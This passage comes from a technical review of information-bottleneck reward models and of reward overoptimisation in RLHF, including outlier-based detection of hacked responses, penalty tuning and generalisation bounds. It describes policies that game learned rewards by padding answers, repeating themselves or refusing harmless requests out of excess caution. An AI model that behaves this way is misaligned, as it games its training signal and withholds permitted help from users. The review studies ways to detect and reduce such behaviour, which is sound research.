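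With a standard reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the gold score fell in the later stages, most clearly when a quarter of the labels were flipped. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout. InfoRM's advantage over the standard model was larger than the standard model's gain from more parameters, and InfoRM also improved with size.

The InfoRM experiments also tested the learned rewards on new prompts, which is the closest they came to a changed environment. When PPO used instructions from Flan, a different dataset from the one used to train the reward models, the gold score of the policy trained with the standard reward model fell significantly, while that of the policy trained with InfoRM held up fairly well.

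The simulation varied the weight of the KL penalty to the reference policy, with 25% label noise. A light penalty made the standard reward model's policy more stable, but weights above 0.001 reduced final performance. InfoRM did better than the standard model at every weight.

The gold-model comparison is the most direct evidence that InfoRM resists overoptimisation, because the gold model is separate from the reward model under test. But the gold model is itself a reward model, trained on data from the same source. If it also rewards padding, a policy that pads its answers will score well on both. The gold model ranks answers by a single score, so its rankings contain none of the cyclic preferences or differences of taste found in human data.

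### Win rates with real comparisons

When people supply the comparisons, there is no gold model, so Miao and colleagues trained policies from Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 compare their answers, judging each pair in both orders. The alternatives to InfoRM included an ensemble, which averages several reward models and subtracts a penalty when they disagree, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models into one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost; the rest were ties. TL;DR is a summarisation task.

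| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

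InfoRM wins every comparison except the one against WARM on AlpacaFarm, which is a draw. The two methods also work well together, with the combination beating WARM alone by 67.9% to 7.9% on harmlessness.

Final win rates can't say much about stability by themselves, because a policy may win by learning more or because its rival fell apart. The 2025 extension tracked win rates against the starting model over the course of training, for four language models. With a standard reward model, the win rate dropped markedly in the later stages. With InfoRM it did not drop on the two helpfulness sets, but it still declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts. So the bottleneck reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. (The learning curves and win rates come without a spread over seeds, so they leave that kind of stability untested.)

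### Overoptimised responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues look for the remaining reward hacking in the latent Z that InfoRM computes for each response. They asked GPT-4 to mark a response as hacked if it repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed from the question. In plots of Z, the trained policy's ordinary responses lay among the reference policy's responses, and its hacked responses lay well away from them. The pattern held for four language models and fifteen sets of prompts. Outliers in the standard reward model's activations did not reliably indicate hacking.

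To turn "well away" into a number, they use the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of Z over the reference policy's responses. The formula measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates.

Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance can rank the same responses differently. Suppose the reference responses are centred on (0, 0), with uncorrelated coordinates whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. A response at (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2² = 4. A response at (0.5, 0.8) is less than half as far away in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.5² + 4² = 16.25, because 0.8 is four standard deviations in the second coordinate. Miao and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, and found that hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily.

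If the reference latents are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as Z has coordinates. For two coordinates, the probability that a reference response lies at least as far out has a simple form:

$$p = e^{-D_M^2/2}$$

The response at (2, 0) has p = e⁻² = 0.135, which is unremarkable, while the one at (0.5, 0.8) has p = 0.0003. At a cut-off of 0.01, the test flags any response with a squared distance above 9.21. The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags. A policy identical to the reference should have a MOP of about 1%, so a MOP of 14% is about 13 percentage points higher than the reference would produce.

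MOP replaced an earlier indicator from the 2024 work, the Cluster Separation Index. That index groups the trained policy's responses into clusters, multiplies each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the nearest reference response, and adds up the results. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of a run with the standard reward model, but it has no natural scale, since doubling the number of responses roughly doubles its value.

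The 1% baseline for MOP depends on the Gaussian assumption, which Miao and colleagues enforce with a filter that keeps only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid. Filtering the reference responses makes their spread look smaller than it is. If the filter dropped the outermost 10% in the two-dimensional case, the test would flag 3.2% of ordinary reference responses instead of 1%. This raises the MOP of every method, so it distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts the absolute values.

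The test also becomes less sensitive to a change in any one coordinate as the number of coordinates grows. With 128 coordinates, the cut-off is about 168 and ordinary responses score 128 on average. A response that is typical in 127 of them is flagged only if it is more than six standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one. With two coordinates, about three standard deviations are enough. The test is therefore better at catching responses that are unusual in many ways at once than at catching a drift along a single feature, such as length.

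MOP did prove useful in one test that measured success separately. Miao and colleagues stopped PPO training on a standard reward model when MOP indicated hacking. GPT-4 then preferred this policy to the starting model more often than it did a policy trained for the full run or one trained with a KL penalty.

### A penalty on outliers

*IBL* (information bottleneck latent regularisation) puts the same distance into the policy's objective. The policy maximises

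$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\, D_M(z)\big]$$

where z is InfoRM's latent for the response and λ is usually 0.1. Despite its origin in the bottleneck, this is not a mutual-information term. It penalises distance from the reference responses, as the KL penalty to the reference policy does, but it measures distance in a different space.

The KL penalty can penalize a policy for rephrasing an answer even when the meaning stays the same. IBL doesn't penalize new wording that leaves Z unchanged, so the policy has more freedom. Miao and colleagues describe IBL as working on distributions, but the formula scores each response separately. A policy that answered every prompt with text whose latent is exactly μ would receive no penalty, although its responses would have lost all their variety. The KL penalty does discourage that kind of collapse.

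It is also less obvious than it looks that IBL stops a policy from running away. Suppose that the reward is a linear function of Z. Moving one unit of distance in the most profitable direction then raises the reward by its own standard deviation among the reference responses. If that is 1, each unit gains 1 and costs 0.1, so the policy can profitably keep going. The penalty only deters moves that go far out for little reward. InfoRM's reward head is not linear, and its scores may level off far from the training data, in which case the penalty would eventually win. (Miao and colleagues also present IBL as a form of pessimism about uncertain rewards.)

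The information penalty worked in the experiments. The table gives the first-named method's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4. PPO used equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

| Comparison | Test set | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against standard | Helpful | 44.6 | 20.4 | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| | Harmless | 56.0 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
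| InfoRM against standard with KL | Helpful | 54.5 | 51.0 | 61.4 | 47.4 |
| | Harmless | 6.5 | −2.2 | 4.7 | −8.1 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM | Helpful | 4.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 3.4 |
| | Harmless | 22.9 | 25.7 | 21.7 | 15.2 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL | Helpful | 44.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| | Harmless | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

On harmlessness, InfoRM without any constraint on the policy lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty for both Llama3 and Qwen2.5. It also lost for both models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts, by 3.1 and 4.0 points. The better reward model did not make up for the missing constraint in these comparisons. InfoRM with IBL won all four.

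The mix of prompts seems to matter a lot. In the 2024 results, InfoRM beat the standard model with a KL penalty by 33 points on harmlessness. The comparable margin for Llama2, from which Vicuna is derived, is only 6.5 points. The 2025 work includes a "low-risk" check with two helpfulness prompts for each harmlessness prompt, and its win rates are almost identical to those from 2024. The 2024 experiment therefore appears to have used the same easier mix, and the check is probably not a new test.

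IBL and the KL penalty give similar results on harmlessness, but IBL does much better on helpfulness. Part of that lead may come from the strength of the KL penalty. For Llama2 and Llama3, InfoRM beat the standard model on helpfulness by more when the standard model had a KL penalty, so the penalty evidently made that model less helpful. Miao and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by hand from eight values, and a weight strong enough to prevent hacking on harmlessness prompts may be too strong for other prompts. Plotting helpfulness against harmlessness over a range of weights for both penalties would show whether IBL offers a better trade-off or only a better point on the same trade-off.

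### Can one trust the judge and the latents?

GPT-4 picked the winners in all these comparisons and also decided which responses counted as hacked, so a blind spot in its judgment would affect both kinds of evidence. In 2024 Miao and colleagues acknowledged that the win rates GPT-4 produces as a judge vary with the wording of its instructions.

Language-model judges' frequent bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain the results. InfoRM's policies wrote considerably shorter answers than policies trained with the standard reward model, and IBL shortened them further, so a judge with that bias would have understated InfoRM's lead. GPT-4 is also probably more reliable at spotting a collapsed policy than at ranking two competent ones, because repetition in an answer is easy to see.

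The evidence from latents is weaker. IBL lowers the distance that MOP measures, so a low MOP for a policy trained with IBL mostly shows that the optimisation worked. A low MOP is stronger evidence for InfoRM without IBL, since maximising a score computed from Z would, if anything, push Z outwards. But Z contains only what the bottleneck keeps. If the penalty has discarded information about a rare but dangerous error, as in the earlier example with length, a policy that starts making that error will produce no outliers, and InfoRM will neither penalise the error nor detect it.

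This also affects the comparison with other methods. Miao and colleagues checked the ensembles and WARM for hacking only by looking for outliers in InfoRM's own latent space, citing their budget. The win rates are better evidence here, and on those InfoRM beat every ensemble and WARM for all four language models and all four test sets.

### Tests by other groups

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used InfoRM as a baseline for their own model, BNRM. It describes each response by non-negative factors, multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight that all responses share, and adds up the products to get the reward. A KL term pulls the factors towards a fixed prior. Averaged over responses, this is again an upper bound on I(X;Z), so BNRM has an information penalty too. (The printed algorithm reverses the arguments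 of the divergence, in which case the bound would not hold.)

The results support InfoRM on reward model accuracy. Across two small Gemma backbones, two training set sizes and four test sets, it beat a standard reward model in 13 of 16 comparisons. Its gains on RewardBench were between 3.2 and 6.7 points, larger on average than in its developers' own tests. All three losses were with the newer backbone, and none exceeded one point. BNRM beat InfoRM in 14 of the 16 comparisons.

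It is unclear how much of BNRM's advantage comes from the information penalty. With the smaller training set and the older backbone, BNRM scored 72.5% on RewardBench, against 64.5% for the standard model. It still scored 72.7% with the KL weight cut to 10⁻⁶, the lowest setting that Duan and colleagues discuss. Most of the advantage may come from the non-negative factors.

The policy results are less favourable to InfoRM. Duan and colleagues compare PPO-trained policies on eight capability benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores, because the averages printed for the baselines do not match those scores.

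| Starting model | Before PPO | Standard (Skywork) | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

InfoRM's policies did no better than their starting models. BNRM's gain on the first model is 7.5 points, not the 12.15 that Duan and colleagues report, and on the second model BNRM does worse than the standard reward model. A trivia test and a reading test account for 94% of BNRM's total gain on the first model. The trivia score rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, more likely because the policy learned the expected answer format than because PPO taught it facts.

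The mismatch in the averages also suggests that Duan and colleagues report the same baseline runs that Li and colleagues reported when they tested DIR. Duan and colleagues list only eight benchmarks, but their printed averages for the starting model, Skywork and InfoRM exactly match those that Li and colleagues gave for nine. The two papers should therefore count as one outside test of InfoRM's policies. In that test, InfoRM's policy also did worse on AlpacaEval than the policy trained with the standard reward model.

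These results are consistent with the finding that InfoRM resists overoptimisation, because the standard reward model's policies did not collapse in the outside test either, so there was little for a bottleneck to prevent. The results do suggest that the large win rates in Miao and colleagues' experiments depend on training conditions in which the standard reward model fails badly. InfoRM's results in Yang and colleagues' tests of CausalRM were also mixed.

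Duan and colleagues also used human judges, which is rare in this work. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from BNRM's policy and its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One expert preferred the trained policy in 52% of pairs and the starting model in 42%, and the other preferred them in 50% and 20%. When GPT-4.1 judged the same two policies on the full set of prompts, the figures were 50% and 22%. All three judges favored the trained policy, though one expert did so by a much smaller margin. The experts did not compare BNRM's policy with one trained on InfoRM or on a standard reward model.

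## How is the weight of the penalty chosen?

Published information weights differ by a factor of more than ten million. The table lists some of those behind the results so far.

| Method | What the weight multiplies | Sign | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-IGL | Information between (S,A) and the decoded reward | Bonus | 10 |
| DIR | CLUB estimate of information about length | Penalty | 1 |
| InfoRM | KL to the prior, summed over both responses | Penalty | 0.1 |
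| PEMIRL | Log-probability of the right context | Bonus | 0.1 |
| CausalRM | KL to the prior, for each of two latents | Penalty | 0.001 |
| VPL, as Kim and Kim ran it | KL to the prior, for a user's latent | Penalty | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Much of this spread comes from bookkeeping, so a weight from one paper means little in another until one has converted it.

β weights a penalty in InfoRM but a bonus in VI-IGL, so raising it makes InfoRM store less information and makes VI-IGL's decoded reward carry more. VI-IGL also has a penalty, with a weight of 1 compared with 10 for the bonus. Dividing the whole objective by 10 changes these weights to 0.1 and 1 without changing the best decoder. The resemblance to InfoRM's penalty weight of 0.1 is a coincidence, because VI-IGL penalises dependence between reactions and actions, while InfoRM penalises stored detail.

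The effective weight of the penalty depends on whether the code sums or averages the KL. If the code averages over InfoRM's 128 coordinates where the formula sums, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.0008. Averaging over the two responses in a comparison also halves the effective weight. The choice between bits and nats makes no difference if the preference loss and the penalty use the same unit, but if the loss is in nats and the penalty in bits, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.144.

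The scale of the main loss matters too. A preference model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693 nats. The discriminator loss of Peng and colleagues is the sum of two averages, one over expert states and one over learner states, so a discriminator that gives every state a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1.386 nats. The same β is therefore half as strong relative to the main loss in their method.

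The coefficient of IBL, the penalty on latent outliers, is even harder to transfer, because it weights a distance against the reward. A reward model whose scores were twice as spread out would need a coefficient of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.1 for the same effect. A larger β probably narrows the spread of the scores, so changing β also changes the effect of a given IBL coefficient. Papers would be easier to compare if they also reported the KL at the end of training, in nats per response.

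### Trying several values

The simplest procedure is to train with several weights and keep the best one. Hu and colleagues did this for VI-IGL, with 16 runs per setting. The table shows the policy's accuracy, in per cent, and its standard deviation across runs. In the noisy rows, a misleading image replaced 10% of the reactions.

| What the misleading image depends on, besides correctness | β = 0 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 | β = 20 |
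|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No noise) | 55.7 ± 27.3 | 69.7 ± 15.6 | 81.6 ± 7.9 | 79.1 ± 9.1 | 72.7 ± 16.4 |
| Nothing (letters) | 60.6 ± 15.5 | 59.5 ± 24.2 | 71.0 ± 16.2 | 71.7 ± 19.3 | 63.0 ± 18.7 |
| The guess | 64.8 ± 17.9 | 68.5 ± 18.8 | 73.6 ± 16.0 | 67.7 ± 20.6 | 58.2 ± 19.5 |
| The picture | 52.4 ± 25.3 | 61.4 ± 13.9 | 72.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 21.1 | 58.0 ± 26.3 |
| Both | 63.4 ± 16.4 | 68.7 ± 20.8 | 65.2 ± 16.3 | 60.2 ± 15.0 | 62.6 ± 11.7 |

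The best β is 10 in three rows, 15 with letters, and 5 when the image depends on both the guess and the picture. These differences are probably due to chance. With 16 runs per cell, the difference between two noisy cells has a standard error of about 6 points, and the two exceptions beat β = 10 by only 0.7 and 3.5 points. One exception may also be a misprint. In another table, for what should be the same runs, Hu and colleagues report 72.1 ± 10.2 for the last row at β = 10, which would make 10 the best value there too.

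Averaging each column over the five rows gives 59.4, 65.6, 72.7, 68.4 and 62.9%. A weight of 20 is thus only slightly better than no bonus at all. Accuracy is already falling at 15, which counts against dropping the penalty and training on the bonus alone, since that would amount to an infinite β. The decline must come from how the networks train together, because β should not affect the exact objective's choice among decoders that read only the reaction. (It is unlikely to be the speed of the critic that estimates the bonus, since the basic algorithm divides that critic's step size by β.)

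A more basic problem is that the sweep used the true reward, because Hu and colleagues scored every policy on 10,000 test images whose digits they knew. In interaction-grounded learning nobody has the true reward, so nobody could run this sweep on the problems VI-IGL is meant for.

One partial substitute is to collect a few explicit verdicts. With 200 of them, the standard error on a policy's accuracy is about 3 points, which is enough to distinguish a failed run from a good one but not β = 10 from β = 15. The other needs no verdicts. For decoders that read only the reaction, one can freeze each decoder, train a fresh critic on held-out interactions, and prefer the decoder with the highest estimated I((S,A);R). That score would have the usual weaknesses of critics, and a decoder that swaps success and failure would get the same score as a correct one.

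Preference data make a grid search easier, because held-out comparisons are available and using them doesn't give the learner information it shouldn't have. But these comparisons may not distinguish well between weights. InfoRM barely differs from a standard reward model on familiar comparisons, so a search scored on them could hardly choose between β = 0.1 and no penalty. InfoRM's sensitivity tests used the policy's performance as judged by GPT-4, and a weight chosen this way depends on GPT-4's preferences. Even with perfect labels, the best weight can depend on the test set. In DIR, raising β from 1 to 10 improved results on hard comparisons and worsened them on easy ones.

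### Setting a budget instead

A different approach is to decide how much information the representation may carry and let training find the weight. Peng and colleagues take one gradient step on the discriminator and its encoder, measure the average KL in the batch, and then update

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \alpha\,(\text{KL} - I_c)\big)$$

where I_c is the information budget and α is a step size. This is *dual gradient descent*. The discriminator's parameters move to lower the penalised loss and β moves to raise it, and the slope of that loss with respect to β is exactly KL − I_c. With a budget of 0.5 nats and, for illustration, a step size of 0.1, three updates might go like this:

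| Update | β before | KL in the batch | Change in β | β after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.6 | +0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The actual step size was 0.00001. At that rate, a KL that stays 2 nats over the budget takes 5,000 updates to raise β from zero to 0.1, so a single unusual batch barely changes β. The maximum in the formula stops β from becoming negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. If the KL stays below the budget, β falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

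The value at which β settles measures how much the discriminator's loss would fall, per nat, if the information budget were raised slightly above its current level. If β settles at 0.2, allowing another 0.1 nats would lower the loss by about 0.02.

Peng and colleagues compared this rule with several fixed weights. When β was too small, the policy did no better than plain GAIL. Large values sped up learning at first but led to a worse final policy. The adaptive rule, with a budget of 0.5, consistently gave the best results. It seems reasonable that no fixed value could match it, since the learner's behaviour moves towards the expert's during training and extra information becomes less useful to the discriminator. The measured KL also stayed close to the budget, as intended. They also mention a possible stricter variant that would raise β according to the worst violation in the data instead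 of the average.

The rule uses only the ordinary training batches, not the true reward, but someone still has to choose I_c. These experiments set it to 0.5 nats for motion imitation and the C-maze, 0.05 for the S-maze, and 0.1 or 0.2 for image generation. These are very different restrictions, since a classifier that sees only Z can reach at most about 95% accuracy at 0.5 nats and 66% at 0.05.

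The paper compares fixed and adaptive weights but not different budgets on the same reward-learning task, so it is unclear how sensitive the results are to the budget. The budget differed tenfold between the mazes, which suggests that one setting did not suit both. The only reason given for the tighter budget is that the S-maze is more complex, which is odd because one might expect a more complex reward to need more information. The weight of the gradient penalty also differed tenfold, so comparing the mazes does not isolate the effect of the budget.

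For image generation, Peng and colleagues report tuning I_c and otherwise keeping the settings of the earlier code they built on, so the bottleneck had one more tuned setting than the methods it was compared with. The gain was small on a dataset of faces for which that code already worked well. A standard measure of image error was 7.25 with both the bottleneck and a gradient penalty, 7.76 with the gradient penalty alone and 7.64 with neither.

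Whether choosing I_c uses the true reward depends on the task. In motion imitation, one can choose it by comparing the character's joint angles with those in the clip, which the learner already has. In the mazes, the obvious score is the true return in the flipped maze, but computing it requires the reward that the method is meant to infer.

### Weights that come from a formula

Some methods take their weight from a derivation, which gives 1 for both PEMIRL and VRM. The derivation requires neither data nor the true reward, but it isn't evidence that 1 is a good value. In practice, Yu and colleagues used 0.1 for PEMIRL's bonus. The derived weight can be a sensible starting point for a search, but a search is still needed.

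ICRM, the reward model that reads N example comparisons in its prompt, has a weight that shrinks as the evidence grows. Write it as β = c/N. Substituting this into Hong and colleagues' formula for the best forecast on a single comparison gives

$$\mu = \frac{1+N/c}{2+N/c}$$

At c = 1 this is (N+1)/(N+2), Laplace's estimate of the chance of another success after N successes in a row. It is 83% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 32. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives 92% for every N, which is too high by Laplace's estimate after four examples and too low after 32. That fits the ablation, in which the shrinking weight did better than the fixed one only with more examples.

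The number N is always known, so the rule needs no extra data, but c must still be chosen. Its weakness is that it counts examples regardless of relevance. For example, 32 comparisons about tone provide little information about a user's views on safety, but they reduce the penalty as much as 32 comparisons about safety would.

### Tuning by outliers

Miao and colleagues propose using MOP, the share of the policy's responses that are outliers in InfoRM's latent space, to guide tuning and early stopping. Computing it requires a set of prompts and answers from both the reference policy and the policy in training, but no human labels or true reward. When InfoRM supplies the reward, the latents are already available.

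MOP works well as a warning signal. In the reported runs, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so even a crude threshold should detect the rise. Early stopping, which worked in the test described earlier, can also make up for a poorly chosen weight because it gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Minimising MOP is a flawed way to choose the weights. A policy that never changes has a MOP of about 1%, the lowest one can expect, so minimising MOP always favours a heavier IBL penalty. The problem is worse for β, because each β produces a different latent space. If β is so heavy that Z carries no information, the latents of both policies are random draws from the same Gaussian. About 1% of them will then count as outliers, so a useless reward model would get the best MOP one can expect.

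Choosing the weight therefore requires a second measure, such as accuracy on held-out comparisons for β and win rates for IBL. It also helps to measure every policy in the latent space of one fixed InfoRM model. Before computing distances, Miao and colleagues pass the latents through a mapping that preserves local differences, and this mapping should also stay fixed.

### Signs of a wrong weight

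When the penalty is too heavy, the KL is close to zero, the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything, and the preference loss is near 0.693. Accuracy on held-out comparisons falls towards 50%. But a KL near zero does not prove that the weight is too heavy. In Kim and Kim's runs, the latent for each user collapsed even at the smallest weight they tried, and lowering β further would probably not have prevented this.

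Damage to rare features is harder to detect. In the earlier example with length and a rare dangerous error, a model that stores both features predicts 80.2% of verdicts correctly, and one that stores only length predicts 79.7%. A test set of a thousand verdicts is too small to distinguish the two models reliably, but a few dozen responses containing the error would be enough.

When a penalty is too light, training behaves as it does without one. A discriminator becomes almost perfect. A reward model becomes much more accurate on its training comparisons than on new ones, and the policy trained on it starts to produce latent outliers. The accuracy gap is easy to miss if the model goes through the data only once, as InfoRM does, because accuracy during training is measured on each batch before the model has trained on it. Measuring the gap requires scoring the training comparisons again afterwards.

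If the bonus is too heavy, the learned reward can vary a lot in ways unrelated to success. In the digit task, random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so a decoded reward that equals 1 half the time suggests that the bonus is too heavy. The same test works in any task where one knows roughly how often random actions succeed.

For a preference reward model, the checks could go in this order:

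1. Find out whether the code sums or averages the KL, and compute the loss of a model that scores everything equally.
2. Train the same architecture with β = 0 as a baseline.
3. Try weights a factor of ten apart. Record the KL and the accuracy on training comparisons, new comparisons and comparisons from an unfamiliar source, and discard any weight whose KL is near zero.
4. Test the remaining models on rare but serious errors.
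5. Train a policy briefly on the best two or three, watch for outliers in one fixed latent space, and ask people to compare a sample of the answers.

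## What justifies the objective, and where does the justification fail?

Tuning β is only worthwhile if the objective favours the right reward at some value of β. People who use information penalties give several reasons to think it does. Most of these reasons are sound, but they support something close to the penalty rather than the penalty itself.

### Keeping only what predicts the feedback

The usual argument for the objective comes from the statistical idea of a minimal sufficient representation. A representation Z of the input X is *sufficient* for the feedback Y if it predicts Y as well as X does, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is *minimal* if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z). A minimal sufficient representation would keep all the evidence about what people chose and drop everything else. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck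 Help Deep Learning?*, trace the bottleneck to this idea.

For comparisons, the minimal sufficient representation is the probability that the first response wins or, equivalently under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards. An ordinary reward model reduces each response to a single score, so it is already trained toward this representation without a penalty. Adding a penalty also discards predictive information that would take too many bits to keep. The claim that the penalty keeps everything relevant is therefore exact only as β approaches zero.

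The more serious objection is that Y records what annotators chose, which may differ from what people want. Miao et al. (2024) define spurious features as those that correlate with the ranking labels but are irrelevant to actual human preferences. Such features carry information about Y, so the first term of the objective favours them.

### When length predicts better than quality

In the earlier example, the penalty dropped a dangerous error because it was too rare to matter on average. The penalty can also drop a common feature. Suppose that the longer response wins 80% of comparisons and the truly better response wins 65%. Both features are balanced, and they are independent given the label. The table gives the information in bits and the value of I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) for encoders that store or drop whole features.

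| What Z stores | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and quality | 1.976 | 0.321 | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Length only | 1 | 0.278 | 0.258 | 0.178 |
| Quality only | 1 | 0.066 | 0.046 | −0.034 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the best choice is to store length and drop quality. Once Z contains length, adding quality provides 0.042 more bits of information about the label but takes 0.976 more bits to store, so storing it improves the objective only if β is below about 0.043. Letting the encoder add noise hardly changes the result, since the best two-valued Z at β = 0.1 still agrees with length more than 99% of the time.

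In this example, the penalty makes the reward model worse. A policy trained on the length-only reward learns to pad its answers and has no incentive to improve them. A reward model that stores both features also encourages padding, but it still prefers better answers once they are all as long as they can be.

The penalty helps if quality is the better predictor. With the 80% and 65% swapped, a weight of 0.1 keeps quality and removes the length bias. The penalty also helps if length is the better predictor only because better answers tend to be longer.

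Changing β cannot separate the helpful case from the harmful one, because the objective depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y. People who really want long answers and hurried people who mistake length for quality can produce the same labels, and training then produces the same reward model for both groups.

### Do generalisation bounds support the penalty?

A defender can reply that the penalty targets chance patterns in a finite dataset and leaves shared biases to other methods. This is a claim about generalisation, so it needs a theorem that connects stored information to the gap between training error and error on new data.

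Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved one. Write D for the training set, W for the learned weights and n for the number of examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, their bound on the average gap is

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(D;W)}{2n}}$$

Xu and Raginsky's bound uses the information that the weights contain about the whole training set. InfoRM penalises I(X;Z), the information that the representation contains about one input after training has fixed the weights. The two can be very different. For example, an encoder could memorise 100,000 comparisons, outputting the recorded winner for each of these and an arbitrary guess for any other. Z never holds more than 1 bit, yet the training error is zero and the error on new comparisons is 50%. By the bound, the weights must contain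 at least 50,000 nats about the training set.

Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a published counterexample of this sort, which refuted an earlier conjecture that a bound could rest on I(X;Z) alone. They prove two bounds of their own. If the encoder was fixed without using the training set, the gap is at most of the order of √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n). This supports InfoRM's choice of a conditional penalty, because it contains the same quantity. If the encoder learned from the training set, as InfoRM's does, the bound needs another term:

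$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+I(D;\phi)+1}{n}}$$

where φ is the learned encoder and the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. The penalty limits only the first term. Going through the comparisons once, as Miao and colleagues do, may well do more to limit the second.

Noisy encoders also pose a difficulty, because the full formula has another term that grows with H(Z|X,Y), the entropy of the noise in Z. Since I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y), an encoder that reduces I(X;Z|Y) by adding noise may not improve the bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that the extra term vanishes for a deterministic encoder, such as one that uses the mean of Z when scoring. But InfoRM's penalty limits the information in the noisy Z, and the means can carry much more.

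Miao and colleagues give a bound for InfoRM in the appendix to their 2025 work and refer to earlier work for the proof. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{gap} \le c^{L/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log I(X;Z)}$$

where L is the number of layers that lose information, c is a constant below 1 and σ measures the spread of the loss. As printed, this cannot be right. It gives no gap at all when I(X;Z) is 1, and the square root of a negative number when I(X;Z) is smaller. The logarithm is presumably a misprint, but removing it doesn't rescue the bound. For the memorising encoder, the corrected formula would allow a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points, and the true gap is 50.

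Even the valid bounds are hard to use. Xu and Raginsky's becomes *vacuous*, meaning that it allows any gap, once the weights contain 2 nats of information per training example. To guarantee a gap below 5 percentage points with 100,000 comparisons, the weights may contain at most 500 nats. For a network of 7 billion 16-bit weights, the crudest estimate counts every possible setting of the weights and gives a bound of about 620, when the largest possible gap is 1. The true information is surely far lower, but it is difficult to measure. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that weights may also contain information about the training set that predictions never use, so it derives bounds from the information in the predictions.

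Kawaguchi and colleagues call their bounds nontrivial because the information in them is finite, which is a weaker property than the bounds being below 1. They report that estimates of the main terms predict the generalisation gap well across a range of networks, which is useful evidence for a correlation. They also say that limiting this information is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

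### A prior or a code length

The KL term also has a Bayesian interpretation. At β = 1, the bottleneck loss is the negative of an evidence lower bound like VRM's. If a hidden Z drawn from the prior p₀ generated the data, minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Under this interpretation, the KL term follows from the rules of probability and needs no separate justification.

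The problem is that the bound is on log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the label with Z averaged over the prior, and this doesn't depend on the text of the responses. If both responses' latents come from the same prior, each response is equally likely to win. The bound therefore can't exceed −ln 2, and a representation that stores nothing reaches that value. This is why a weight of 1 makes constant scores optimal, as shown for VRM in the section on preference models. The prior could be made to depend on the text, but the KL to such a prior no longer bounds I(X;Z).

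The Bayesian argument works better when one hidden variable explains many observations. In VPL, a user's context m accounts for all of that user's comparisons, and the text enters the model separately. The argument also works for the weights. Xu and Raginsky add a penalty on I(D;W) to the average loss and relax it to a KL divergence from a prior over weights. The solution draws weights with probability proportional to the prior times e^(−loss/λ), where λ is the penalty coefficient. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the labels and λ = 1/n, this distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

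Leibfried and Grau-Moya justify their penalty on policies with an inference argument. The hidden variable is the trajectory, and the observation is an artificial success signal whose log-probability is proportional to total reward. They also fit the prior over actions, which turns the expected KL divergence into mutual information. The derivation doesn't determine how heavy the penalty should be, because the constant of proportionality is free.

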